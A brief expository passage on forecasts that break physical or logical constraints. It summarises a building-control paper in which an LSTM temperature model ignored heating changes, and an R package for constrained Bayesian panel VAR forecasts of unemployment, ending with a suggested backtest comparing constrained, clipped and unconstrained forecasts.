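A model with low errors can still make physically implausible forecasts. *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares models of indoor temperature. An LSTM's predictions matched the measurements, but its predicted temperature stayed the same when the heating or cooling power changed. Such violations of physics increased with more training data, while networks with built-in physical constraints had none. These constraints concern how temperature responds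 to heating and cooling, so the result does not show how often a forecast daily low would exceed the forecast high.

*Forecasting with Bayesian Panel Vector Autoregressions Using the R Package bpvars* (2026) describes software that makes it easy to compare constrained and unconstrained forecasts fairly. In the paper's example, the unconstrained forecast intervals for unemployment include negative rates. Changing one setting keeps every simulated rate between 0 and 100 while leaving forecasts of economic output unconstrained. A forecaster could estimate both versions on data up to some past date, clip a copy of the unconstrained simulations to the same range, and compare the unconstrained, clipped and constrained forecasts with what happened next.
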